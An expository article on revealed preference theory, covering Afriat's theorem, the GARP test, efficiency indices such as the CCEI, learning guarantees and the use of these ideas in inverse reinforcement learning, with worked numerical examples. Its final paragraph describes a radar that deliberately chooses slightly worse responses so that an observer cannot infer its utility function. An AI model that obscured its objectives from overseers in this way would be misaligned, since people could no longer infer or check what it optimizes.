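# Inferring preferences from choices with Afriat's theorem and GARP, and its use in inverse reinforcement learning and value learning

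## Testing choices for consistency and recovering a utility function

Revealed preference theory is the part of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. In the basic case, an economist has a record of the prices a shopper faced on each occasion and the bundle of goods the shopper bought. The economist wants to know whether the shopper could have been maximizing some utility function and, if so, to find such a function. A utility function gives every bundle a number, with higher numbers for bundles the shopper likes better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the same test to a machine, a radar that adapts its signals to its target. The paper treats this as a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour.

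Paul Samuelson started the theory in 1938 with the rule that someone who picks x when y is available should not, on another occasion, pick y when x is available. Hendrik Houthakker extended the rule to chains of choices in 1950. According to Demuynck and Hjertstrand's *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (2019), both assumed that the economist knows the whole demand function, meaning what the person would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat needed only a finite list of purchases. He circulated his result as *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data* (1964) and published it in 1967. Hal Varian turned it into a practical method in *The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (1982). "Nonparametric" means that the method doesn't require assuming a formula for the utility function.

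### Running the test

A utility function rationalizes the data if every bundle the person bought has at least as much utility as anything else in its budget set, the set of bundles that cost no more at the same prices. Without a further restriction, a constant function rationalizes any data because it gives every bundle the same utility, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (2024). The usual restriction is that more is better. A weaker one, local nonsatiation, also rules out constant functions. It requires that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is another that the person likes more.

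The test relies on two consequences of local nonsatiation. First, the person spends the whole budget. Second, if y cost strictly less than the chosen bundle x, then y is strictly worse than x. This is because some affordable bundle close to y is better than y, and x is at least as good as that bundle.

Take three purchases of two goods. At prices (1,2) the person buys 6 units of the first good and 2 of the second. At prices (2,1) the purchase is (2,6), and at prices (1,1) it is (3,3). The first step of the test is to work out what each bundle would have cost on each occasion:

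| Occasion | Cost of (6,2) | Cost of (2,6) | Cost of (3,3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1,2), bought (6,2) | 10 | 14 | 9 |
| Prices (2,1), bought (2,6) | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| Prices (1,1), bought (3,3) | 8 | 8 | 6 |

The next step is to compare the costs in each row with the amount the person spent. On the first occasion the person spent 10, and (3,3) would have cost 9. Because (3,3) was cheaper, (6,2) is directly and strictly revealed preferred to it. The bundle (2,6) would have cost 14, more than the person spent, so the first choice gives no information about it. By the same reasoning, (2,6) is strictly revealed preferred to (3,3) in the second row. On the third occasion the person spent 6 and could afford neither of the other two bundles.

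The second step adds chains of comparisons. If x is directly revealed preferred to y, and y to z, then x is revealed preferred to z even if the consumer never chose between x and z directly. Varian finds all such links with Warshall's algorithm, which computes the transitive closure of the relation. For each observation k in turn, the algorithm checks every pair i and j, and if there is a link from i to k and one from k to j, it adds a link from i to j. With n observations this takes about n³ steps, so a list of a hundred purchases needs around a million, which a computer can do quickly.

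The last step is to look for contradictions. For every pair in which xᵢ is revealed preferred to xⱼ, the economist checks whether the person ever chose xⱼ when xᵢ was strictly cheaper. If that never happens, the data satisfy the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, or GARP. As *The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) puts it, a cycle of revealed preferences is allowed as long as every bundle in it costs exactly the budget of the one before, since the person may be indifferent among them.

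The three purchases satisfy GARP. The only revealed preferences are for (6,2) over (3,3) and for (2,6) over (3,3), and both of the other bundles cost more than (3,3) when the person bought it. Faster tests exist for very long lists of purchases. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (2016) cites an algorithm by Talla Nobibon, Smeulders and Spieksma whose running time grows only with the square of the number of observations.

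### What Afriat's theorem adds

A utility maximizer must satisfy GARP, because a cycle with a strict link would require some bundle to have more utility than itself. Afriat's theorem proves the converse, so GARP is the only restriction that utility maximization places on data of this kind. The modern version establishes that four statements are equivalent.

1. Some locally nonsatiated utility function rationalizes the data.
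2. The data satisfy GARP.
3. For each observation i there are a number Uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ such that, for every pair i and j, Uᵢ ≤ Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ).
4. Some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function rationalizes the data.

In the third statement, pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is the cost of bundle i minus the cost of bundle j at the prices of occasion j. Both costs are in the cost table. For instance, p₁·(x₃ − x₁) = 9 − 10 = −1.

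The inequalities look odd at first, but they have a simple origin. Suppose that the person has a smooth, concave utility function u. Concave means that the graph of u never rises above any of its tangent planes, so

u(xᵢ) ≤ u(xⱼ) + ∇u(xⱼ)·(xᵢ − xⱼ),

where ∇u(xⱼ) is the list of marginal utilities at xⱼ, one for each good. A person who has spent a budget as well as possible gets the same extra utility from the last unit of money on every good. (This leaves aside goods of which the person buys none.) Marginal utilities are then proportional to prices, ∇u(xⱼ) = λⱼpⱼ, and λⱼ is the marginal utility of money on occasion j. Put that into the first inequality, write Uⱼ for u(xⱼ), and the third statement appears. The function u has dropped out. What remains is a list of 2n unknown numbers, the Afriat numbers, and a finite set of linear inequalities that they have to satisfy.

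Getting back from the numbers to a function takes one more idea. Each observation j supplies a flat upper limit on the utility of any bundle x, namely Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ). Afriat's function takes the lowest of these limits:

U(x) = minⱼ {Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(x − xⱼ)}.

*Two New Proofs of Afriat's Theorem* (Fostel, Scarf and Todd, 2003) shows in two lines that U explains the observed choices. At a purchased bundle xⱼ, the limit from observation j is exactly Uⱼ, and the inequalities guarantee that no other limit is lower, so U(xⱼ) = Uⱼ. Any other bundle x in the budget set of occasion j costs no more than xⱼ, so pⱼ·(x − xⱼ) is zero or negative, and the limit from observation j keeps U(x) at or below Uⱼ. The purchased bundle therefore maximizes U over the budget set. Each limit is a straight-line function that rises with every good, and the minimum of several such functions is continuous, strictly increasing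 and concave. The third statement therefore implies the fourth, which trivially implies the first.

The hard part is deriving the numbers from GARP. According to Fostel and colleagues, Afriat's own argument is correct when no two bundles cost exactly the same at the prices of either purchase. Ties cause trouble because raising λⱼ, the usual way to fix a violated inequality, has no effect when the cost difference it multiplies is zero. Erwin Diewert in 1973 and Varian in 1982 gave proofs that cover ties.

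Varian's proof is an algorithm. It ranks the observations from the top down:

1. Pick an observation that no remaining one beats, in the sense that any remaining bundle revealed preferred to it is also revealed inferior to it. Group it with all the bundles that are tied to it in this way.
2. Give the first group U = 1 and λ = 1.
3. For each later group, compute Uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) for every observation j already placed and every member i of the new group. The group's U is the smallest of these numbers and of the Uⱼ themselves.
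4. Set the group's λ to the largest of 1 and all the ratios (Uⱼ − U) / pᵢ·(xⱼ − xᵢ).

The ratios in the last step need positive denominators, which the ranking guarantees. If a bundle xⱼ from an earlier group had cost no more than xᵢ on occasion i, then xᵢ would be revealed preferred to xⱼ, and the algorithm would have placed xᵢ in that group or an earlier one. Within a group, GARP rules out negative cost differences, so members can share one utility level.

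On the three purchases the algorithm starts with (6,2) and gives it U₁ = 1 and λ₁ = 1. Next comes (2,6). Its limit from the first observation is 1 + 4 = 5, the existing level is 1, and the smaller is 1, so U₂ = 1 and λ₂ = 1. For (3,3) each of the first two observations gives a limit of 1 − 1 = 0. Hence U₃ = 0, and since the ratios are only 1/2, λ₃ = 1. With a and b for the amounts of the two goods, Afriat's function becomes

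U(a,b) = min{a + 2b − 9, 2a + b − 9, a + b − 6}.

The utility function gives 1 to each of the first two purchases and 0 to the third. On the third occasion, the person had 6 to spend, so a + b − 6 could not exceed zero and no affordable bundle was better than (3,3).

An alternative to programming the ranking is to give the inequalities to a linear programming solver, as n² constraints on 2n unknowns. Solvers do not accept strict inequalities such as λⱼ > 0, so Krishnamurthy requires λⱼ ≥ 1 instead. This works because multiplying all the unknowns by the same positive constant preserves the inequalities.

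### Why no such data can refute concavity

The theorem's first statement requires only a nonsatiated utility function, while the fourth requires a well-behaved concave one, yet the two statements are equivalent. So if any nonsatiated function fits a finite list of purchases, a concave one fits too. Concavity implies that someone who is indifferent between two bundles likes a mixture of them at least as well, which is doubtful for, say, two medicines that interact badly. But no list of purchases at fixed prices per unit can count as evidence against concavity.

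This is partly because, with such prices, the edge of the budget set is a straight line, or a flat plane with more than two goods. A person who dislikes mixtures buys on one side or the other, never in the region where the dislike would show. Samuelson wrote in 1950 that points in such regions are "shrouded in eternal darkness", and Polisson and Renou borrowed the phrase for *Afriat's Theorem and Samuelson's 'Eternal Darkness'* (2016).

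According to their paper, another part of the reason is that the same ranking can be expressed with different utility numbers. Suppose that the person in the example ranks (6,2) first, (2,6) second and (3,3) last, and that these bundles are given utilities 6, 1 and 0. No concave function can have these values and rationalize the purchases. Mixing one part of (6,2) with four parts of (3,3) gives (3.6, 2.8), which costs exactly 10 at prices (2,1). Concavity would give this mixture a utility of at least 6/5, more than the 1 assigned to (2,6), so the person should have bought the mixture instead. The inequalities cannot be satisfied either, because they would require λ₂ to be at least 5/4 and at most 1. But the number 6 was arbitrary. Utilities 2, 1 and 0 express the same ranking and satisfy all the inequalities with every λ equal to 1. Polisson and Renou show that any ranking of the purchased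 bundles that is consistent with the data can be given numbers, spaced closely enough at the top, that extend to a concave function.

Concavity becomes testable when utility levels can't be relabeled freely. This is the case in choice under risk, where expected utility fixes the ratios between utility differences. Concavity can also become testable when budget sets have curved boundaries.

### How much the data pin down

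Varian organized the subject around three questions: whether the data are consistent with utility maximization, what they show about the person's preferences, and what they imply about purchases at prices not yet observed. For the first, the GARP test gives a yes or no, which doesn't show how serious a failure is or how easy the test was to pass. The answers to the other two are usually ranges, because the utility function the algorithm produces is one of many that fit the data.

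Some of that multiplicity is harmless because utility here is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the values matters. Doubling every value of U, or replacing U with its exponential, leaves every choice unchanged. The recovered function puts (6,2) one unit above (3,3), but the size of that gap has no meaning. The λ's also don't measure how much the person needs money, since they change with the scale of U.

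The remaining multiplicity is in the ranking itself. With every λ still at 1, all six inequalities hold for both U = (2,1,0) and U = (1,2,0). One of these functions ranks (6,2) above (2,6), the other ranks it below, and the function from Varian's algorithm ranks the two equally. All three rationalize the same purchases. The data do not rank these two bundles because the person could not afford both on either occasion. Fostel and colleagues warn against reading much into the constructed function for this reason. If the person could afford none of the other purchased bundles at the time of each purchase, the inequalities have a solution for every possible ranking of the bundles.

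Varian instead recovers two bounds on the set of bundles that the person prefers to a given one. For (3,3), the inner bound is the set of bundles that have higher utility than (3,3) under every concave, increasing function that fits the data. It includes both other purchases, anything with more of both goods than (3,3), and mixtures. For example, (4.5, 2.5) is halfway between (6,2) and (3,3), so a concave function gives it at least the average of their utilities. The outer bound excludes every bundle revealed to be worse than (3,3), which here means every bundle that costs less than 6 at prices (1,1).

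The data do not determine how bundles between the bounds rank against (3,3). The bundle (6,1) costs 7 at prices (1,1), so the purchase of (3,3) for 6 does not show that (3,3) is preferred to it. Afriat's function above gives (6,1) a utility of −1, which is below that of (3,3). But λ₁ can drop from 1 to 1/4 without breaking any inequality, and the function then gives (6,1) a utility of 0.5, which is above that of (3,3). The inner bound also assumes that the consumer does not dislike mixtures, which the purchases cannot test. Someone who does dislike them could have bought the same three bundles and still like (4.5, 2.5) less than (3,3).

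Extrapolation needs no such assumption. Suppose prices are (1,1) again and the person now has 8 to spend. The budget alone allows anything from 0 to 8 units of the first good. The earlier purchases narrow this range if we treat the new purchase as a fourth observation and require all four to satisfy GARP. Buying (7,1) would violate GARP. It cost only 9 at prices (1,2), when the person spent 10 on (6,2), so (6,2) is strictly better. But (6,2) costs exactly 8 now, so the person would be choosing (7,1) over a better bundle within the budget. The same reasoning excludes every purchase with more than 6 units of the first good, and the second observation excludes every purchase with fewer than 2. Any purchase with 2 to 6 units is consistent with GARP, so by Afriat's theorem some utility function explains it together with the three earlier purchases.

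So three purchases cut the range in half. A single recovered function would give a narrower forecast, but the data would not support the extra precision. The function from Varian's algorithm reaches its highest affordable value anywhere from 3 to 5 units. Fostel and colleagues' procedure for finding Afriat numbers sets observations aside one by one and then puts them back, giving each the highest utility that the inequalities permit. On the same three purchases, setting aside the third and then the second produces U = (1,5,0) and λ = (1, 1, 2.5), and the resulting function predicts exactly 2 units. Setting aside the third and then the first produces a function that predicts exactly 6. Both functions fit the data perfectly, but their predictions are as far apart as the data allow.

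More observations would narrow the range, and *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) studies how the preferences that fit a growing list of choices converge to the person's true ones. Krishnamurthy argues that a single best guess, such as a least-squares fit, is useless with the short lists that economists usually have. He reports a set-valued estimate, which keeps every utility function compatible with the data, and derives predictions from the whole set.

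## Judging what a failure or a pass is worth

Records of real purchases often fail the GARP test, and the test does not show how badly. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that exact maximization is not an interesting hypothesis. It is very unlikely that any consumer maximizes exactly, so with enough data an economist can always reject it. For most purposes, the important question is whether a person comes close to maximizing, and Varian proposed measuring closeness in money.

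### Measuring the distance from GARP

Two purchases are enough to fail GARP. At prices (1,2) a shopper buys (2,4), and at prices (2,1) they buy (4,2). Each purchase costs 10, and the other bundle would have cost 8 at the same prices. Each bundle is therefore strictly revealed preferred to the other, and no nonsatiated utility function can explain both choices.

The usual measure is Afriat's Critical Cost Efficiency Index (CCEI). To compute it, the economist treats a bundle as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the shopper spent. The CCEI is the largest e, up to 1, at which the data satisfy GARP. In the example, both comparisons are strict as long as 10e is more than 8, so the CCEI is 0.8. For longer lists, a binary search finds the index. In the example, GARP fails at e = 1, holds at 1/2 and 3/4, and fails at 7/8 and 13/16, so the index is between 0.75 and 0.8125,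 and each further test halves that range.

Echenique, Lee and Shum's money pump index measures what a trader could earn from a shopper's inconsistency. The trader buys (2,4) for 8 at prices (2,1) and sells it to the shopper for 10 at prices (1,2), then does the same with (4,2) with the prices swapped. The trader earns 4 and the shopper spends 20 in total, so the index is 0.2. If the data contain more than one cycle, the index is the average over all of them, which is very hard to compute for long lists of purchases. The Houtman–Maks measure is the largest number of purchases that satisfy GARP together. In the example it is one, because the economist has to drop one of the two purchases.

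*Who Is (More) Rational?* (Choi, Kariv and colleagues, 2014) points out in its online appendix that a single bad contradiction lowers the CCEI even if all the other purchases are consistent, while many small ones can leave it high. The Houtman–Maks count has the opposite weakness, since a contradiction worth a cent can require dropping as many purchases as one worth half the budget. Varian's refinement of the CCEI allows a different e for each purchase. In the example, setting one e just below 0.8 and leaving the other at 1 is enough to remove the contradiction, so the average cut is 10% instead of 20%.

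Exact ties cause a further problem. Suppose the second purchase is (4,3) instead of (4,2). At prices (1,2) it would have cost 10, which is what the shopper spent on (2,4). GARP still fails, because (4,3) cost 11 at prices (2,1) and (2,4) would have cost only 8. But any e below 1 removes the tie, and the contradiction disappears. The CCEI is therefore 1, the same as for a perfectly consistent shopper. If the shopper buys slightly more, say (4,3.01), there is no tie and GARP holds.

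| Second purchase | GARP | CCEI | Money pump index | Purchases to drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2) | fails | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 of 2 |
| (4,3) | fails | 1 | 0.14 | 1 of 2 |
| (4,3.01) | holds | 1 | 0 | none |

The CCEI misses the failure in the middle row. The other two measures detect it, but they jump when the purchase changes by a hundredth of a unit. Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, proved that no continuous index gives a perfect score to exactly those data that satisfy GARP, so every index has one of these defects. They don't consider it serious that the CCEI misses some failures, because whenever the index is 1, an arbitrarily small change to the purchases makes the data consistent. An experimenter can also avoid such misses. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, showed that if prices are drawn at random from a continuous distribution and people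 spend their whole budgets, then with probability one the CCEI equals 1 only when GARP holds.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Economists commonly take a CCEI of 0.8 to mean that the shopper wastes 20% of the budget. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) still uses this reading. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste implies the shopper could have got the same thing for less money. The same thing can't mean the same utility, since no utility function fits the choices. It could mean the same bundles. In the example, buying each bundle on the other occasion would save 20%, but only because the example is symmetric. Echenique gives another pair of purchases, each costing 1, where the other bundle would have cost 0.5 on the first occasion and 0.8 on the second. The CCEI is again 0.8, but swapping the purchases would save 35%.

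The index does support a narrower claim, which Echenique takes from Polisson and Quah. If the CCEI is 0.8, there is a utility function under which the shopper could never have bought a better bundle by spending 20% less, and 20% is the smallest percentage for which such a function exists. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the CCEI on similar grounds, as a measure of approximate cost efficiency.

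Echenique also objects to ranking people by their CCEI. He imagines two shoppers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of tastes. One set puts 90% of the budget into the second good, and the other puts 90% into the first. Alice follows the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob switches every period. Most people would call Alice more consistent, but both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks measure separates them, since dropping one of Alice's ten purchases makes the rest consistent, while five of Bob's have to be dropped. In another of Echenique's examples, the shopper with the less stable tastes gets the higher CCEI. Even where the ranking is right, a rise of 0.05 from 0.5 may reflect a very different change in behaviour from the same rise from 0.8. A low CCEI therefore shows that at least one contradiction can only be removed by shrinking the budgets a lot, but it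 doesn't show how much of the person's behaviour is inconsistent.

### How consistent people are

Choi and colleagues ran their experiment online with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a subject divided points between two accounts by choosing a position on a budget line. A computer then selected one of the accounts with equal probability, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, the computer selected one round, and the subject received a quarter of a euro for each point that counted in that round.

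Choi and colleagues found a mean CCEI of 0.881. Of their subjects, 22.8% never violated GARP, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian had suggested by analogy with the 5% level in significance tests. Younger subjects and those with more income or education were more consistent. Among subjects who managed their household's finances, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15 to 19% more household wealth. Echenique's objections apply to this regression, because it treats equal steps in the CCEI as equal steps in rationality. But the results were very similar with the Houtman–Maks measure, so they probably don't depend on the peculiarities of the CCEI.

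The scores don't show why people fail. Choi and colleagues suggest that subjects may fail because they miscalculate, click in the wrong place, use a rule of thumb that gives inconsistent answers, or judge gains and losses from a reference point that moves between rounds.

### Errors in the records

Outside the laboratory, a consistent shopper can fail GARP because the quantities were recorded wrongly. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a test for this that Varian published in 1985. It assumes that each true quantity is the recorded one times 1 + ε, where the errors ε are independent and normal with mean zero and variance σ². The economist finds the corrections to the recorded quantities that make the data satisfy GARP with the smallest sum of squares, M. If the shopper was consistent, the true errors are one set of corrections that works, so M can't be larger than the sum of their squares.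 The sum of the squared errors divided by σ² has a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each recorded quantity. If M/σ² is above the distribution's 95th percentile, errors in the records are unlikely to explain the failure.

In the two-purchase example, the smallest corrections lower the quantities in (2,4) by 4% and 16% and raise both quantities in (4,2) by 8%. The two bundles then cost the same at prices (1,2), and slightly larger corrections remove the contradiction. The squares of the four corrections add up to M = 0.04. With four recorded quantities, the 95th percentile is 9.49.

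The economist rarely knows σ, so Varian calculated how large it would have to be for measurement error to explain the failure. Here the threshold is the square root of 0.04/9.49, or about 0.065. An economist who believes the typical error is smaller than 6.5% should conclude that the shopper was inconsistent, and one who believes it is larger can blame the records. The test is lenient because M is usually smaller than the sum of the true squared errors.

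Fleissig and Whitney's alternative is easier to compute but even more lenient. It finds the smallest sum of money that must be added to every cost difference in Afriat's inequalities for them to have a solution, which is 2 in the example. The economist then simulates errors of a plausible size to see whether they could produce such a sum.

### When passing is easy

In his 1982 paper, Varian tested US consumption data for 1947–78 and found no violation of GARP. The data could hardly have failed the test, because incomes rose and relative prices moved little. A typical year's budget therefore covered everything people could have bought the year before, so later bundles were revealed preferred to earlier ones. A violation would have required an earlier budget that also covered a later bundle. Varian also used the data to bound changes in the cost of living, and only 1974 and 1975 tightened the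 bounds.

Likewise, if the shopper in the two-purchase example has 21 to spend on the second occasion instead of 10, no pair of purchases can violate GARP. Anything affordable on the first occasion is then affordable on the second, but nothing that costs 21 at prices (2,1) was affordable on the first.

A test's power is the chance that it catches a chooser who isn't maximizing anything. Calculating it requires a model of such a chooser. In the standard model, from Bronars in 1987, a shopper spends the whole budget and picks a random point on the budget line, with every point equally likely. With 10 to spend on both occasions, the budget lines in the example cross at (3⅓, 3⅓). GARP fails if the first purchase contains less than 3⅓ of the first good and the second contains less than 3⅓ of the second good. Each condition holds on a third of its budget line, so the test catches a random shopper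 with probability 1/9.

The consistent shopper who bought (6,2), (2,6) and (3,3) faced the same two budgets and a third, with 6 to spend at prices (1,1). A random shopper fails on those three budgets with probability 13/45, or about 29%. The consistent shopper's pass is weak evidence of maximization, since about seven in ten random shoppers would also pass.

Adding budgets quickly makes GARP harder for random choices to pass if the budget lines cross. Choi and colleagues drew 25 lines at random for each subject. Every line met at least one axis at 50 points or more and neither axis beyond 100, so the slopes varied a lot while the budgets stayed similar in size. All 25,000 of their simulated random choosers violated GARP. These choosers had a mean CCEI of 0.659, and only about 5% scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real subjects. Comparing subjects with random choosers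 is more informative than using a fixed threshold, because it accounts for how hard it was to score well on those budgets.

Pass rates need the same correction. Demuynck and Hjertstrand recommend a measure called predictive success, which is the pass rate minus the share of random choosers who would pass. It is 0.228 − 0 = 0.228 for the Dutch subjects, and zero for a test that all subjects and all random choosers pass.

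An experimenter who sees each choice before setting the next budget can pick one on which more of the possible choices would violate GARP. If a subject buys (2,4) at prices (1,2), a budget of 8.1 at prices (2,1) just covers the same bundle, which now costs 8. Almost half of the points on the new budget line would contradict the first purchase, compared with a third when the budget is 10. The drawback is that any such contradiction is small, with a CCEI above 0.98.

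A test with high power against random choice may have low power against more orderly kinds of inconsistency, such as Alice's one odd period in ten. A subject can also pass a powerful test by following a simple rule to cope with a complicated task. Choi and colleagues note that the preferences revealed this way may not be the subject's true ones.

### From fitting to forecasting

A utility function that fits every past purchase may still predict the next one badly. Beigman and Vohra studied this problem in 2006 using statistical learning theory. In their setting, prices and budgets are drawn from a fixed but unknown distribution, and a learner has to predict future purchases from a finite number of past ones. They proved that if the learner assumes only that utility is increasing and concave, no finite number of purchases guarantees accurate predictions for every distribution.

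When budgets never cross, GARP allows any pattern of purchases. Suppose prices stay at (1,1) and income varies between 10 and 11. The shopper could spend everything on the first good at an income of 10.1 and everything on the second at 10.2, and by Afriat's theorem some increasing, concave utility function would fit. A thousand purchases at different incomes would leave the purchase at a new income completely open. In learning theory terms, the class of utility functions has infinite fat-shattering dimension, which means that for any number n, there are n budgets on which the purchases can be high or low, by a fixed margin, in every combination.

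Real shoppers rarely behave like this, and ruling it out makes learning easier. Beigman and Vohra showed that if the utility functions satisfy a "bounded-jump" condition, the dimension is finite, so a finite sample is enough.

Stronger assumptions give a usable estimate of how many purchases are needed to predict a shopper's choices. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) assumes that utility is linear, with a fixed value per unit of each good, and that the shopper can buy at most one unit of each. Such a shopper buys goods in order of value per unit of money until the budget runs out. So if the shopper buys more of good i than of good j, the ratio of i's value to j's is at least the ratio of their prices. The algorithm collects these bounds for every pair of goods and predicts purchases using any values that satisfy them. With d goods and an error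 rate of ε, it needs on the order of d²/ε purchases, ignoring logarithmic factors.

In *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014) reduced the number of purchases needed to d/ε, where d is the number of goods and ε is the error rate, and proved that no method can do better. With ten goods and an error rate of 5%, that means 200 purchases instead of 2,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also covered other classes of utility, the easiest being Leontief utility, where goods are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. A single purchase reveals those proportions, so the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with the number of goods. All these guarantees hold only if the utility function belongs to the assumed class, or nearly so, and future budgets come from the same distribution as past ones.

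Chambers, Echenique and Lambert obtained a more hopeful result with much weaker assumptions about the form of utility. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, an experimenter asks a subject to choose between pairs of alternatives. These come from a set with members arbitrarily close to every possible alternative, and the experimenter eventually asks about every pair in the set. The result assumes that preferences are locally strict, meaning that whenever x is at least as good as y, some alternative near x is strictly better than some alternative near y. It also assumes that the set of candidate preferences is closed, meaning that it contains the limits of its own sequences. Under these assumptions, preferences that fit the growing data converge to the subject's true ones, whichever fitting preferences the experimenter picks at each stage.

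The closedness condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers from 0 to 1, the subject always prefers the larger number, and the experimenter never offers exactly 0. A utility function that equals 1 at 0, drops to 0 at 1/k, and climbs back to 1 at 1 fits any finite list of the subject's choices if k is large enough. But as k grows, these functions approach a preference that ranks 0 among the best alternatives, although the subject ranks it last. The experimenter can exclude such functions by restricting the candidates, for example by putting upper and lower limits on marginal utility.

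The method also works when the subject makes mistakes. The experimenter then picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest choices. This estimate converges if the experimenter draws the pairs at random, the subject chooses the better alternative more than half the time, and exact indifference has probability zero. The experimenter doesn't need to know how often mistakes happen.

This is compatible with Beigman and Vohra's result because convergence only concerns what happens eventually, and the experimenter can ask about any pair. Beigman and Vohra required one sample size that is enough for every shopper and every distribution of budgets, and their learner cannot choose the budgets. Chambers and his co-authors can guarantee a sample size only by also assuming that the set of candidate preferences has finite VC dimension, which limits how many patterns of choice it can fit. Expected utility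 preferences meet this condition. For someone with a few hundred purchases and no control over the budgets, the accuracy of a forecast therefore depends heavily on an assumption about the form of utility, the kind of assumption Afriat's method was meant to avoid.

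## Applying the method to inverse reinforcement learning

A shopper's purchase doesn't affect the next budget, but many agents make choices that affect what they can do later, such as a driver who changes lanes. The usual model of these agents is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in some state, receives that state's reward and takes an action. The state and action together determine the probability of each possible next state. An optimal agent maximizes the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

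Afriat asked which utility functions explain a list of purchases, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell asked which reward functions make an observed policy optimal.

| | Shopper | Agent in an MDP |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer sees | Prices and purchases | The action taken in each state |
| What limits the agent | The budget | Where each action can lead |
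| What the observer infers | The utility of bundles | The reward of states |

### Which rewards make a policy optimal

R is the vector of rewards, one for each state. Pₐ is the matrix of probabilities of moving between states if the agent always takes action a, and P* is the same matrix for the observed policy. V is the expected discounted sum of rewards from each state under the observed policy. It equals the current reward plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by γ, so V = R + γP*V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP*)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix.

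In every state, an optimal policy takes an action that leads to the highest expected V. The current reward doesn't matter for this comparison, because the agent receives it whatever it does. The policy is therefore optimal exactly when, for every action a,

(P* − Pₐ)(I − γP*)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives the condition this way. Like Afriat's inequalities, the condition is linear in the unknowns, so a linear programming solver can find solutions if the observer knows the chances of moving between states. With ten states and four actions there are 30 inequalities, one for each action that the agent passed over in each state.

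A constant reward always satisfies these conditions. If every state has the same reward, every state also has the same V, and no action leads anywhere better than another, so both sides are zero whatever the agent does. A constant utility function likewise fits any shopper's choices, and economists rule it out by assuming that more is better. That assumption isn't available here, since the left lane of a road is not "more" than the right lane.

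IRL methods add other assumptions instead. Ng and Russell choose a reward with a large margin, under which the observed policy does much better than the alternatives. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the agent is more likely to take better actions but doesn't always take the best one. Under this assumption, a constant reward would make all actions equally likely, so it fits an agent with clear habits poorly. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and acknowledge that their method may not recover the expert's true reward.

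### Learning a reward from gambles

Suppose an agent can move to state A or state B, where it will stay forever, and it always moves to A. With γ = 0.9, staying in A is worth 10·r(A) and staying in B is worth 10·r(B), so the agent's choice implies r(A) ≥ r(B). The observer learns nothing more from this choice, however often the agent repeats it.

Adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them by a positive number, leaves the best policy unchanged. If A is better than a third state C, the observer can therefore set r(A) = 1 and r(C) = 0. Now let the agent choose between staying in B forever and a gamble that puts it in A forever with probability q and in C forever otherwise. The gamble is worth 10q and staying is worth 10·r(B), so the agent should accept the gamble if q is above r(B) and refuse it if q is below r(B). If the agent accepts at q = 0.5 and refuses at q = 0.3, then r(B)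 lies between 0.3 and 0.5.

Each value of q creates a different environment. Varying q, like giving a shopper budgets that cross, helps the observer narrow down the agent's preferences and makes it possible for the agent to fail the consistency test. If q were never below 0.5 and the agent always accepted, the observer would learn only that r(B) is at most 0.5. If the agent accepted at 0.5 and refused at 0.6, no reward function with A better than C would explain both choices.

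The gambles also yield information that Afriat's theorem can't provide. Only the order of a shopper's utilities matters, but squaring the rewards here can change the choices even though it preserves their order. An r(B) of 0.4 would become 0.16, and the agent would then accept the gamble at q = 0.3. The choices therefore show that r(B) is between 30% and 50% of the way from r(C) to r(A). A further gamble at q = 0.4 would halve that range. This extra information depends on assuming that the agent weights rewards by their true probabilities.

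### Testing before estimating

Most IRL methods assume that the agent is optimal and go straight to estimating its reward. Krishnamurthy runs Afriat's test first and estimates the utility function only if the agent passes.

His main application is a test of whether a radar tracking an aircraft adapts its signals optimally. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) treats the aircraft's manoeuvres as prices and the precision of the radar's measurements as the quantities bought. To get a budget, the paper assumes that the radar uses a Kalman filter, a standard method of tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, and that limited resources keep the precision of its tracking below a fixed level. In a second version, the radar divides its time among several drones. The share of time it gives to a drone is the quantity, and the precision with which it can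 already predict that drone's movements is the price.

The analogy is weakest for the budget, because a shopper's prices can be observed but the analyst has to derive the radar's prices from a model of its tracker. If the model is wrong, an optimal radar may fail the test, or a radar that optimizes nothing may pass. A radar may also deliberately choose worse responses to confuse the observer. Krishnamurthy's monograph gives an algorithm that finds responses that barely satisfy Afriat's inequalities while giving up as little performance as possible. He reports that small sacrifices in performance can hide the utility function well.

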